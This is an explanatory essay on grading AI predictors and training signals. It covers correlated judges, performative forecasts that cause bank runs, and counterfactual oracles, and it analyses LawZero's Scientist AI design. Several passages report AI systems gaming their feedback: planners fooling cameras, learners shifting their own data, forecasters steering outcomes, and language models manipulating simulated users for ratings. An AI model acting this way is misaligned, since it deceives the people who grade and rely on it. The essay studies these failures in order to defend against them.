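*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that judges from the same family of models shared more errors than judges from different families, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.34. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though it still did better than any single member. A developer with a few judges from one family would therefore gain more by adding a judge from another family than by adding another from the same one.

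When two references give different results, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't reveal which. Perkin-Elmer had three instruments, and the two it disregarded showed the same kind of distortion. It had no rule, fixed in advance, for what to do when instruments gave different results. Some staff in the polishing division were deeply concerned about the readings, but NASA's board found no sign that anyone had formally raised this outside the division. The board wanted independent tests and outside review of inconsistent data. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the telescope's optics, but a much cheaper test could have caught an error this large.

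Independence is harder to maintain against a system that searches for plans. Suppose a planner considers a million ways to guard the diamond, of which 10 keep it safe. If each of two cameras is independently fooled by 1% of the bad plans, about 100 bad plans fool both, and a planner that picks any plan that looks good will probably pick a bad one. With a third independent camera, only about one bad plan would fool all three. But a planner that can cover one camera can probably cover three, so the failures would no longer be independent. Arbital's *Environmental goals* similarly argues that if a second signal is added to report interference with the first, a sufficiently capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with the second too.

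### Checks after the fact

A latent fact can become observable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position.

Developers can use this by opening the vault on randomly chosen days, after the model has answered. Suppose they open it in a fraction *a* of cases and otherwise grade by the footage. When a picture covers the camera and the diamond is gone, the truthful "no" earns a point if they open the vault, and "yes" earns one if they don't. The truthful answer therefore scores higher on average only if *a* is more than one half. If a check counts *w* times as much as an ordinary grade, the truthful answer scores higher when *aw* is greater than 1 − *a*. With checks in 5% of cases, *w* has to be more than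 19. The developers could also grade only the cases they check, which would favor the truthful answer at any rate of checking, but at 5% would leave them with a twentieth of the feedback.

The model must not be able to tell which days the developers will check, and the check has to be sound. A thief who leaves a convincing fake would fool the people who open the vault, and a model trained on their findings might learn to predict what they will find instead of what is true. The check also has to happen while someone can still act on it, and the evidence has to survive until then. Perkin-Elmer had left its null corrector in place at the top of the test tower, and a reading from July 1990 was almost identical to one from 1982. The board could therefore measure the misplaced lens and calculate its effect on the mirror, which engineers needed to know to design corrective optics.

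### Abstention

A model could answer "I don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, and a grader could withhold uncertain grades. Under Friedl and colleagues' scoring rule, "I don't know" would earn nothing, because only a matching value earns a point. Suppose developers award *c* points for it instead, with *c* between 0 and 1. A model that maximises its expected score then abstains whenever its chance of matching the evaluator is below *c*. If the evaluator is reliable, the model abstains when it is unsure of the truth. But in the covered-camera case, a simulator can predict with near certainty that the developers will conclude that the diamond is still there, so it confidently answers "yes".

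It helps more if the grader abstains when a camera and a scale under the diamond disagree, because giving no reward avoids teaching the model to repeat the camera's mistake. If the disagreements reveal every predictable mistake, the first theorem no longer applies, but the second still does, because the cases where the grader abstains are now outside training and the model's behaviour in them depends on how it generalises. The developers also lose feedback on the cases where they need it most.

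Withholding a verdict delays work and costs money, so somebody must have the authority to do it. NASA's board recommended that quality staff have clear authority to stop work over unresolved problems and report to top management independently of the project. Perkin-Elmer's quality staff reported to the project's own manager and had no access to the locked laboratory where their colleagues assembled the null corrector.

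## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster trained on resolved questions cannot change the answers, but people usually want forecasts of future events so that they can act on them. If a forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, the forecaster has influenced the outcome used to grade the forecast. The feedback is then not anchored to an independent reference, even if the outcome is recorded accurately and the grader works as designed.

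### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability *q* gets the best expected score by announcing *q*, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text.

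In the expected Brier penalty, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), the first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the event's uncertainty. The earlier argument for honesty assumes that the announcement doesn't affect *q*, and most work on scoring rules leaves this assumption unstated. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the buyer of the forecast can influence the event.

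Now let the probability of the event depend on the announcement, so that *q* = *f*(*p*). The expected penalty becomes

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The forecaster can now lower the penalty in two ways, by being more accurate or by making the event more certain.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the name *performative* to predictions that, once announced, change the probability of what they predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast is a *fixed point* if it remains correct once announced, so that *p* = *f*(*p*). Similarly, the paper calls a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model scores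 better when each is graded on the data it brings about.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the published probability is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, they panic and a run happens with probability 0.99.

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
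|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.2500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Both 0.05 and 0.99 are fixed points, so a forecaster can honestly announce either. But the expected penalty for announcing 0.99 is only about a fifth as large, so a forecaster that minimises its expected penalty will announce 0.99 and cause the run. About 99 of every 100 banks it warned about would suffer a run, and a reader who saw only that record might conclude that the warnings were valuable.

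The score favors whichever forecast makes the outcome more certain, and the depositors in this example are more predictable when they panic. If an alarming forecast led to a run only 90% of the time, the penalty for an honest alarm would be 0.09, and the calm forecast would score better.

### Why exaggeration can pay

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate, which is unusual. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only fixed point. They also show that, under mild conditions, if *f* is a smooth function drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

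For the Brier score, a short calculation shows why. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½).

The left-hand side is the amount by which the forecaster misstates the probability. It is zero only if the forecast is ½ or if a small change in the forecast does not affect the event. The bank example meets the second condition, because the depositors react only when the forecast crosses ½. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the forecaster gains by reporting a probability further from ½ than the true one.

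In one case of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, an event has probability 0.7 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the announced forecast. The forecast equals the resulting probability at the fixed point, 0.75, where the expected penalty is 0.1875. Announcing 0.833 raises the true probability only to 0.767, so the forecast is too high, but the expected penalty falls to 0.1833 because the event has become more certain.

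The same equation limits the misstatement to at most half the slope of *f*, because *p* is never more than ½ away from ½. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the probability by one point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most five points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 randomly generated kinds of influence. The best-scoring forecasts missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

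A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. If the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as the designer likes. But any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee whatever accuracy the designer wants. Even with two outcomes, the rule gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or lowest fixed point, so it might still reward causing a bank run.

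### Retraining until the forecast holds

A developer can avoid rewarding influence by treating each set of outcomes as fixed. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, fits the next forecast to that frequency, and repeats. Each new forecast is then *f* applied to the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty function is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

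The fixed point that retraining reaches depends on the starting forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and retraining that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. A forecaster that maximised its Brier score would instead forecast a 100% chance of a run, after which a run would happen 94.6% of the time. Retraining settles on a forecast that matches the resulting probability of a run, and it doesn't select an outcome for being predictable, but it doesn't select one for the depositors' benefit either.

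A fixed point may also not exist. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so every forecast is wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of reaction makes accurate economic forecasts impossible in general. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a correct public forecast always exists if the public's reaction has no sudden jumps.

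*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learning program can find such forecasts efficiently, even when the reaction is abrupt, if it is allowed to choose its announcements partly at random. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 49% or 51%. Half the outbreaks would then be large, which matches the average forecast of 50%. But large outbreaks would never follow an announcement of 51%, so anyone who checked the two announcements separately would see that the forecasts were wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining doesn't need the tight conditions either, if the learning method does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

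Matching the outcomes is a weak standard, though. If each event happened with exactly the probability forecast, a forecaster that always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have the worst Brier score of any honest forecaster, while one that said only 0% or 100% would have a perfect score. Perdomo treats such cases as a reason to consider which outcomes a forecaster should bring about. Influence is sometimes the purpose of forecasting, as when people forecast disease to prevent it. But accuracy alone should not decide which influence a forecaster has, as the bank run shows.

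### Learners that shift their own data

Ordinary training resembles retraining, because each adjustment treats the data as given. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether treating the data this way is enough to stop a learner from making its own task easier. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for changes in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes.

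In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The best prediction is 0 for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. In another, a learner can give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step, although its training is supposed to count only the current reward. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never took these opportunities.

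The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners then often made later rounds easier. The measure of success was the same, but selection favoured learners that had, by chance, improved their own future conditions. Q-learning failed the second test in three of five runs even without population-based training. A learner that usually repeats its last action tends to meet good conditions when it makes the generous choice, so it credits that choice with rewards that its earlier choices produced.

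In both tests, moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each inherited conditions another had created, reduced the problem to nearly the ordinary level. This method did not work in a simulated news service, where reading an article increased a user's interest in similar ones and dissatisfied users left. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

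*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a newer experiment that deliberately trained this influence into a model. The model predicts the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker chooses among them based on the predictions. When the training took account of the model's effect on the choice, its predictions became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate over all eight. The model was steering the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped improving. Hudson thinks the same incentive could arise by accident, for example if companies compete and the models with the best scores survive, or if a model trained on history later finds that it can affect events.

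Language models can also learn to influence their feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on feedback from simulated users sometimes steered those users away from actions that would have led to bad ratings. This resembles a forecaster influencing the events that determine its score, although the models were not making forecasts.

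### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecast often affects an event only through somebody's response to it. In that case, the forecaster could give a separate probability for each possible response, such as the chance of a bank run if the central bank lends to the bank and the chance if it doesn't. These probabilities don't depend on what the forecaster announces. A Covid forecaster, for example, could correctly say that a large outbreak will happen without distancing and won't happen with it.

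But the forecaster may still influence which response people choose. Suppose a company wants to fund whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the company funds A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for A and is honest about B, the company funds B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The company doesn't discover the lie because it never tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out this kind of problem in general.

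Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the others. Steering the company towards a predictable project would improve every forecaster's raw score equally, so none would gain from it. The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In the eight-action experiment, this scoring kept the model from learning to steer and removed most of the steering from a model that had already learned it.

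Boeken and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the event's uncertainty from the penalty, which leaves only the forecast's error. In the bank example, the penalties for 0.05 and 0.99 would both become zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the panic. The uncertainty is hard to estimate because the grader has to see at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same response, which is possible for loan applicants but not for a run on one particular bank.

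### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* removes the influence from the graded cases altogether. An *oracle* here is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure:

1. The oracle gives its answer to a sealed system.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer permanently, which happens with a small probability ε.
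3. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic grader waits for the event, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If *S* is the score and *E* means that the answer is hidden, the oracle's expected reward for an answer *p* is ε times the average of *S* given *E*. Since ε is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect which answer is best. When *E* happens, nobody has read *p*, so *p* cannot have changed the event being forecast, and McCarthy's assumption holds again. The best answer is therefore the true probability of that event given that nobody reads the answer. Like the third envelope, this reference is what would have happened without the system's influence.

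The effect on the bank run depends on how depositors behave when they see no forecast. Suppose they are as calm as after a reassuring forecast, so that the probability of a run is 0.05. An answer of 0.99 now has an expected penalty of 0.93, because depositors never see it and so it can't cause a panic. The oracle does best by answering 0.05, which is still correct when the newspaper prints it.

Now suppose rumours are going round, and without a forecast the probability of a run is 0.6. The oracle answers 0.6. When the newspaper prints this, the depositors panic, and the probability rises to 0.99. By assumption, they would have stayed calm if it had printed 0.05. The oracle's answer can therefore still cause a run, but the procedure removes its reason to cause one, because training doesn't favour an answer for the effects of releasing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*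 (2026) calls this property consequence invariance.

Limiting the oracle to a few short answers would not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a plain "yes" is enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this limit as a separate design, since a very short message is unlikely to contain an elaborate manipulation, but they warn against asking such an oracle questions where giving an answer can make it come true.

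### Answers about a world without the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody sees the forecast, a company makes a fixed profit *c*. If investors and customers see it, the company makes 0.7*c* plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company with *c* = 6, the network forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8 if the forecast is published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but the training does not push the network toward it.

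This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when people ask about future risks, they want the answers to lead to action that makes those answers wrong. A public health agency wants to know how bad an outbreak would be if nobody acted on the forecast, so that it can act. But for a company planning next year's budget, a forecast that is always too low once published is a bad forecast.

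People can ask the oracle only questions that an automatic grader can settle even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. For instance, if they ask whether a new treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody sees the answer.

### The price of hidden answers

If the random draw hides 1% of answers, the oracle receives about one graded answer per hundred questions. The earlier comparison of two forecasters needed about 340 graded answers, so here it would take about 34,000 questions. Hiding half the answers would cut this to about 680, but people would go without half the answers they asked for. A contributor to the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that a learner might wrongly treat the zero scores for published answers as evidence that those answers were bad. Another contributor suggests skipping the update whenever an answer is published.

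Ordinary training on past events could produce most of these answers, but a forecaster that learned from last year's data may be wrong this year because conditions change. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that this is why the random draw is valuable. Because the draw comes after the answer and the oracle cannot predict it, the graded questions are a fair sample of current ones.

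Medicine has a similar problem. If doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively, fewer of them fall ill, and a risk score retrained on the results will rate such patients as low-risk. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a low risk of pneumonia for asthma patients because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose treating some patients without using the score, then retraining it on their results. A larger holdout group gives a better score but leaves more patients without its guidance. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that holding patients out must not expose them to an unacceptable risk of harm, but notes that hospitals that don't record which treatments followed from a score may have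 no other way to update it.

Other forecasters can also undo the protection. If the draw hides one oracle's answer and people respond by asking a second oracle, the first is in effect forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Separate companies with their own oracles would have to coordinate. If two oracles answer the same question and each has an independent 1% chance of being hidden, both answers stay hidden for only one question in 10,000 on average, compared with one in 100 if they shared a random draw.

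The grader and the store of hidden answers also need protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic grader, but several commenters in the forum discussion doubt that engineers could guarantee this against a very capable system. One of them notes that people can't check the hidden answers for manipulation, because the method depends on nobody reading them.

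## Scientist AI: training a predictor on a record it cannot change

A counterfactual oracle still needs a grader that waits for future events and that the oracle can't influence. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, doesn't need such a grader. Its core is a *Predictor* that trains only on a fixed record of the past, and its training doesn't depend on what people do with its answers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in 2025. He and his colleagues describe the design and argue for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026).

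Bengio and colleagues want to avoid *implicit agency*, their term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it to the way developers now train language models. Developers first train the models to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then reward them for answers that raters approve of, which favours answers that influence raters. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a system only to estimate probabilities, and leave decisions to ordinary code that people can inspect.

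### Keeping "X is true" apart from "someone said X"

In the first step, *contextualisation*, a program rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² is recorded as something the society's FAQ stated in 2025, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

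Whether the claim is true is then a question for the Predictor to answer from the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the report = odds before it × *P*(report | claim true)/*P*(report | claim false).

Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. A laboratory that tests it will report success 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One report of success raises the chance that the drug works to 43%, and three independent reports raise it to 87%. If the second and third laboratories only copied the first, the chance stays at 43%. A source that would make the claim whether or not it was true doesn't change the odds, however often it repeats it.

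Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. Each additional copy of the claim would make a model that imitates text more likely to repeat it, while a Predictor trained on contextualised data would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

Few claims in ordinary text can be checked by measurement, so a Predictor could learn only to predict what people say. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the training program to include "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody claims X. They expect such facts to provide most of the explanations, because a single fact can explain many separate reports in different languages, as well as measurements. This is an assumption they want to see tested by experiment.

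The rewriting program is part of the measurement channel. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for it but do not provide an algorithm. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees high, its log would still count as a direct measurement, so the error would enter the record as fact.

### A target that the record settles

The record *D*ₙ contains *n* observations and doesn't change during training. The designers also choose a prior, *P*₀, which assigns a probability to every possible causal description of the world and favours short descriptions. Together the two determine a Bayesian posterior,

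*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

which is the probability that a statement *y* is true, given the context *x* and everything in the record. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, *y* is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the answer is 0.05.

The Predictor, *Q*, should give the same answers as the posterior, *P*ₙ. Under Requirement 3.34, the training penalty *J*(*Q*) is zero if *Q* matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The posterior is therefore the reference, and the Predictor cannot change it once the designers have chosen the prior and closed the record. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *honest* if it reports the posterior regardless of the effects of doing so. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the record may be incomplete or misleading.

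Nobody can compute the posterior over so many statements. Training has to approach it indirectly, by penalising predictions that conflict with the record or with one another. One such check uses the law of total probability. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes a statement *z* that bears on the question, and the Predictor should satisfy

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *Q*(not *z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, not *z*).

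Suppose the Predictor gives a drug a 55% chance of passing its trial when queried directly. When queried in steps, it gives a 70% chance that the drug blocks a certain enzyme, an 80% chance of passing if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The steps imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, so at least one of the Predictor's numbers is wrong, and training can penalise the gap before anyone runs the trial.

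Ordinary language models don't reliably pass even simpler checks. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier work found that the probabilities they give to an event and its opposite don't always add up to 1. *Latent Coherence* itself tests frontier models on the case that matters for Scientist AI, in which nobody states *z* and the model has to infer it from evidence. A predictor could pass every consistency check and still be far too sure that the drug will fail, and only the record can correct that.

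### Released answers as interventions

People may act on the Predictor's answers, so the Predictor also has to forecast their effects. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the Predictor's estimate, *Q*, from the answer that people receive, *Q̃*. They treat *Q̃* as an *intervention*, written do(*Q̃* = *q*), meaning somebody sets its value from outside.

An intervention can affect later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. If a careful forecaster announces a 99% chance of a run on a bank, readers may infer that the bank was already in trouble. But when the Predictor answers a question that includes do(*Q̃* = 0.99), the announcement may change its estimate of what depositors will do next, but not its estimate of the bank's condition beforehand.

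For the bank in the earlier example, the Predictor should assign a run a probability of 0.05 if the newspaper prints 0.05, and 0.99 if it prints 0.99. These are correct answers to different questions, so the Predictor gains no accuracy by favoring the panic. The *Scaffold*, the code around the Predictor, chooses what to print. It searches for a performative fixed point, and if there are several, it selects one by a criterion that people have written down and audited. That criterion can be the lowest risk of harm, which would select 0.05.

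The choice of criterion matters. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another criterion, which is to choose the answer that commits least about the future. If a panic led to a run only 90% of the time, the fixed points would be 0.05 and 0.90. This criterion would select 0.90 because it is closer to one half, and that prediction would make a run 90% likely.

Training may include simulated chains of events that start from a released answer. Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal pass back through *Q̃* into *Q*. The training program can then correct the Predictor for misjudging what a given answer would cause, but it can't adjust the Predictor towards answers that would make events easier to forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these what-if questions accurately remains an open problem. The July paper suggests staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes,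 and adding the results to the record.

The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*. The designers name a harmful event *H*, and the Scaffold compares its probability if it releases the answer with its probability if it withholds it:

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold), where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The Scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates that releasing this number has a 30% chance of leading to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, then Δ is 3.75. The answer would make the odds of harm about 42 times higher, and the Scaffold returns no prediction.

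### Consequence invariance as a rule for training

Requirement 3.36 forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to the penalty, the rule for updating the Predictor, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. He gains from a correct forecast and can affect the match, so he can predict a loss and then throw the game. The Predictor may also be able to affect events, but its training ends before they happen, so training cannot reward it for making a forecast come true.

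The rule also forbids rewards for *good* consequences. Training may penalise the Predictor for misjudging how likely a forecast is to cause a bank run, but not for causing one, which the guardrail is meant to prevent.

Without the clause about saved versions, developers could train several Predictors by the rules, release them all, and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, most learners began to shift their own data only when the researchers added this kind of selection.

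### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

Requirement 3.36 concerns the training code. Definition 5.2 describes what a lack of interest in consequences would look like in the Predictor's answers. It uses reshufflings of the possible worlds, written σ, that leave the past alone and preserve every prior probability. A simple case swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

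*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ. It must therefore give heads and tails the same probability, one half.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. The record lies in the past, so σ leaves it unchanged, and σ also preserves the prior:

*P*ₙ(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *P*₀(σ*y*, σ*x*, *D*ₙ)/*P*₀(σ*x*, *D*ₙ) = *P*₀(*y*, *x*, *D*ₙ)/*P*₀(*x*, *D*ₙ) = *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*).

A partly trained network will almost certainly lack this symmetry, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be symmetric instead. The penalty must satisfy *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), and an update from one predictor to another must be as likely as the same update with both predictors reshuffled by σ.

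A penalty that favours particular outcomes fails this test. Suppose *J* gives one of two equally accurate predictors a lower penalty only because its answers make heads more likely. The symmetry requires both penalties to stay the same when heads and tails are swapped, but a penalty that favours heads would then favour the other predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that the symmetry excludes the most direct violations of Requirement 3.36. They have not worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the requirement, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to certify the symmetry by questioning a finished system.

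The symmetry is also of little help when the past makes some outcomes more likely than others. A bank run and a calm day at the bank have different probabilities, so no reshuffling simply swaps them. In such cases, the rule about the training code has to provide the protection.

### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a position *z* that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the released forecast for a step to the right is between ¼ and ¾, the actual probability of that step equals the forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct once released, and a predictor could steer the walk without being wrong. To bring *z* to 5, the predictor would forecast ¾ at every position below 5 and ¼ at every position above.

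The relevant reshuffling swaps left and right. Under it, the forecast of a right step at *z* must equal the forecast of a left step at −*z*. Let *b*(*z*) be the push to the right, meaning the forecast minus ½. The symmetry then requires

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

| Push to the right at | −3 | 0 | 3 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards 5 | +¼ | +¼ | +¼ | No |
| Steering towards 0 | +¼ | 0 | −¼ | Yes |

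Steering the walk towards 5 from both sides breaks the symmetry, as does steering it towards any other single target except 0. A predictor that pulls the walk towards 5 on the right must therefore pull it equally towards −5 on the left.

The mirror symmetry allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This control is strong, since with the pushes in the table the walk spends about 93% of its time within two steps of 0, whereas an unsteered walk is typically 100 steps away after 10,000 steps. A predictor could therefore keep the walk near 0 and still satisfy both the accuracy requirement and the mirror symmetry.

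Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In a second version, the positions form a ring, and a random draw after the Predictor's release decides where the walk starts. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. The full definition covers every reshuffling, so in other situations it may rule out more than a mirror does. How much it rules out depends on how many reshufflings there are and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, which the paper doesn't analyse. An outcome that the past already singles out, such as keeping things as they are, might be as unprotected as 0 is on the line.

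### The safety bound

Real training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to stop at a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. They measure this increase using the posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities.

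They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in one band have nearly the same penalty *J*. Two numbers matter:

- *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts with random settings.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

Let *t* be any step of training and *B* a band. The probability of a dangerous Predictor at that step is

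Σ_B *P*ₜ(dangerous | *B*) *P*ₜ(*B*) ≤ *C*_bad *R*_shell Σ_B *P*ₜ(*B*) = *C*_bad *R*_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1 and tells us nothing.

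The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to 100 users. Suppose this harm takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

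A geometric version treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a high-dimensional space. If the direction is random and 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, those 100 receive 1% of the squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they receive 10% or more is below 10^−313. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely change the penalty.

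These tiny numbers assume that the errors are independent. A single fault in the Predictor, such as underestimating every risk that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 wrong judgements. If one network in a million had that fault, and it was enough to cause the harm, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption the chatbot calculation gives little idea of how large *R*_shell is.

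Even if dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks, training could still find them, just as it finds the extremely rare networks that can answer questions about chemistry. The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training rewards knowledge of chemistry but not danger, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward.

| Part of the argument | Status |
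|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, if *C*_bad is finite |
| *R*_shell is small | Argued from the number of coordinated errors |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued from the lack of a signal towards danger |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| A Predictor that matched the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

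The last assumption can fail even if every answer passes the guardrail. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, just under the threshold, and the effects add up. Together they multiply the odds by about 148, which raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

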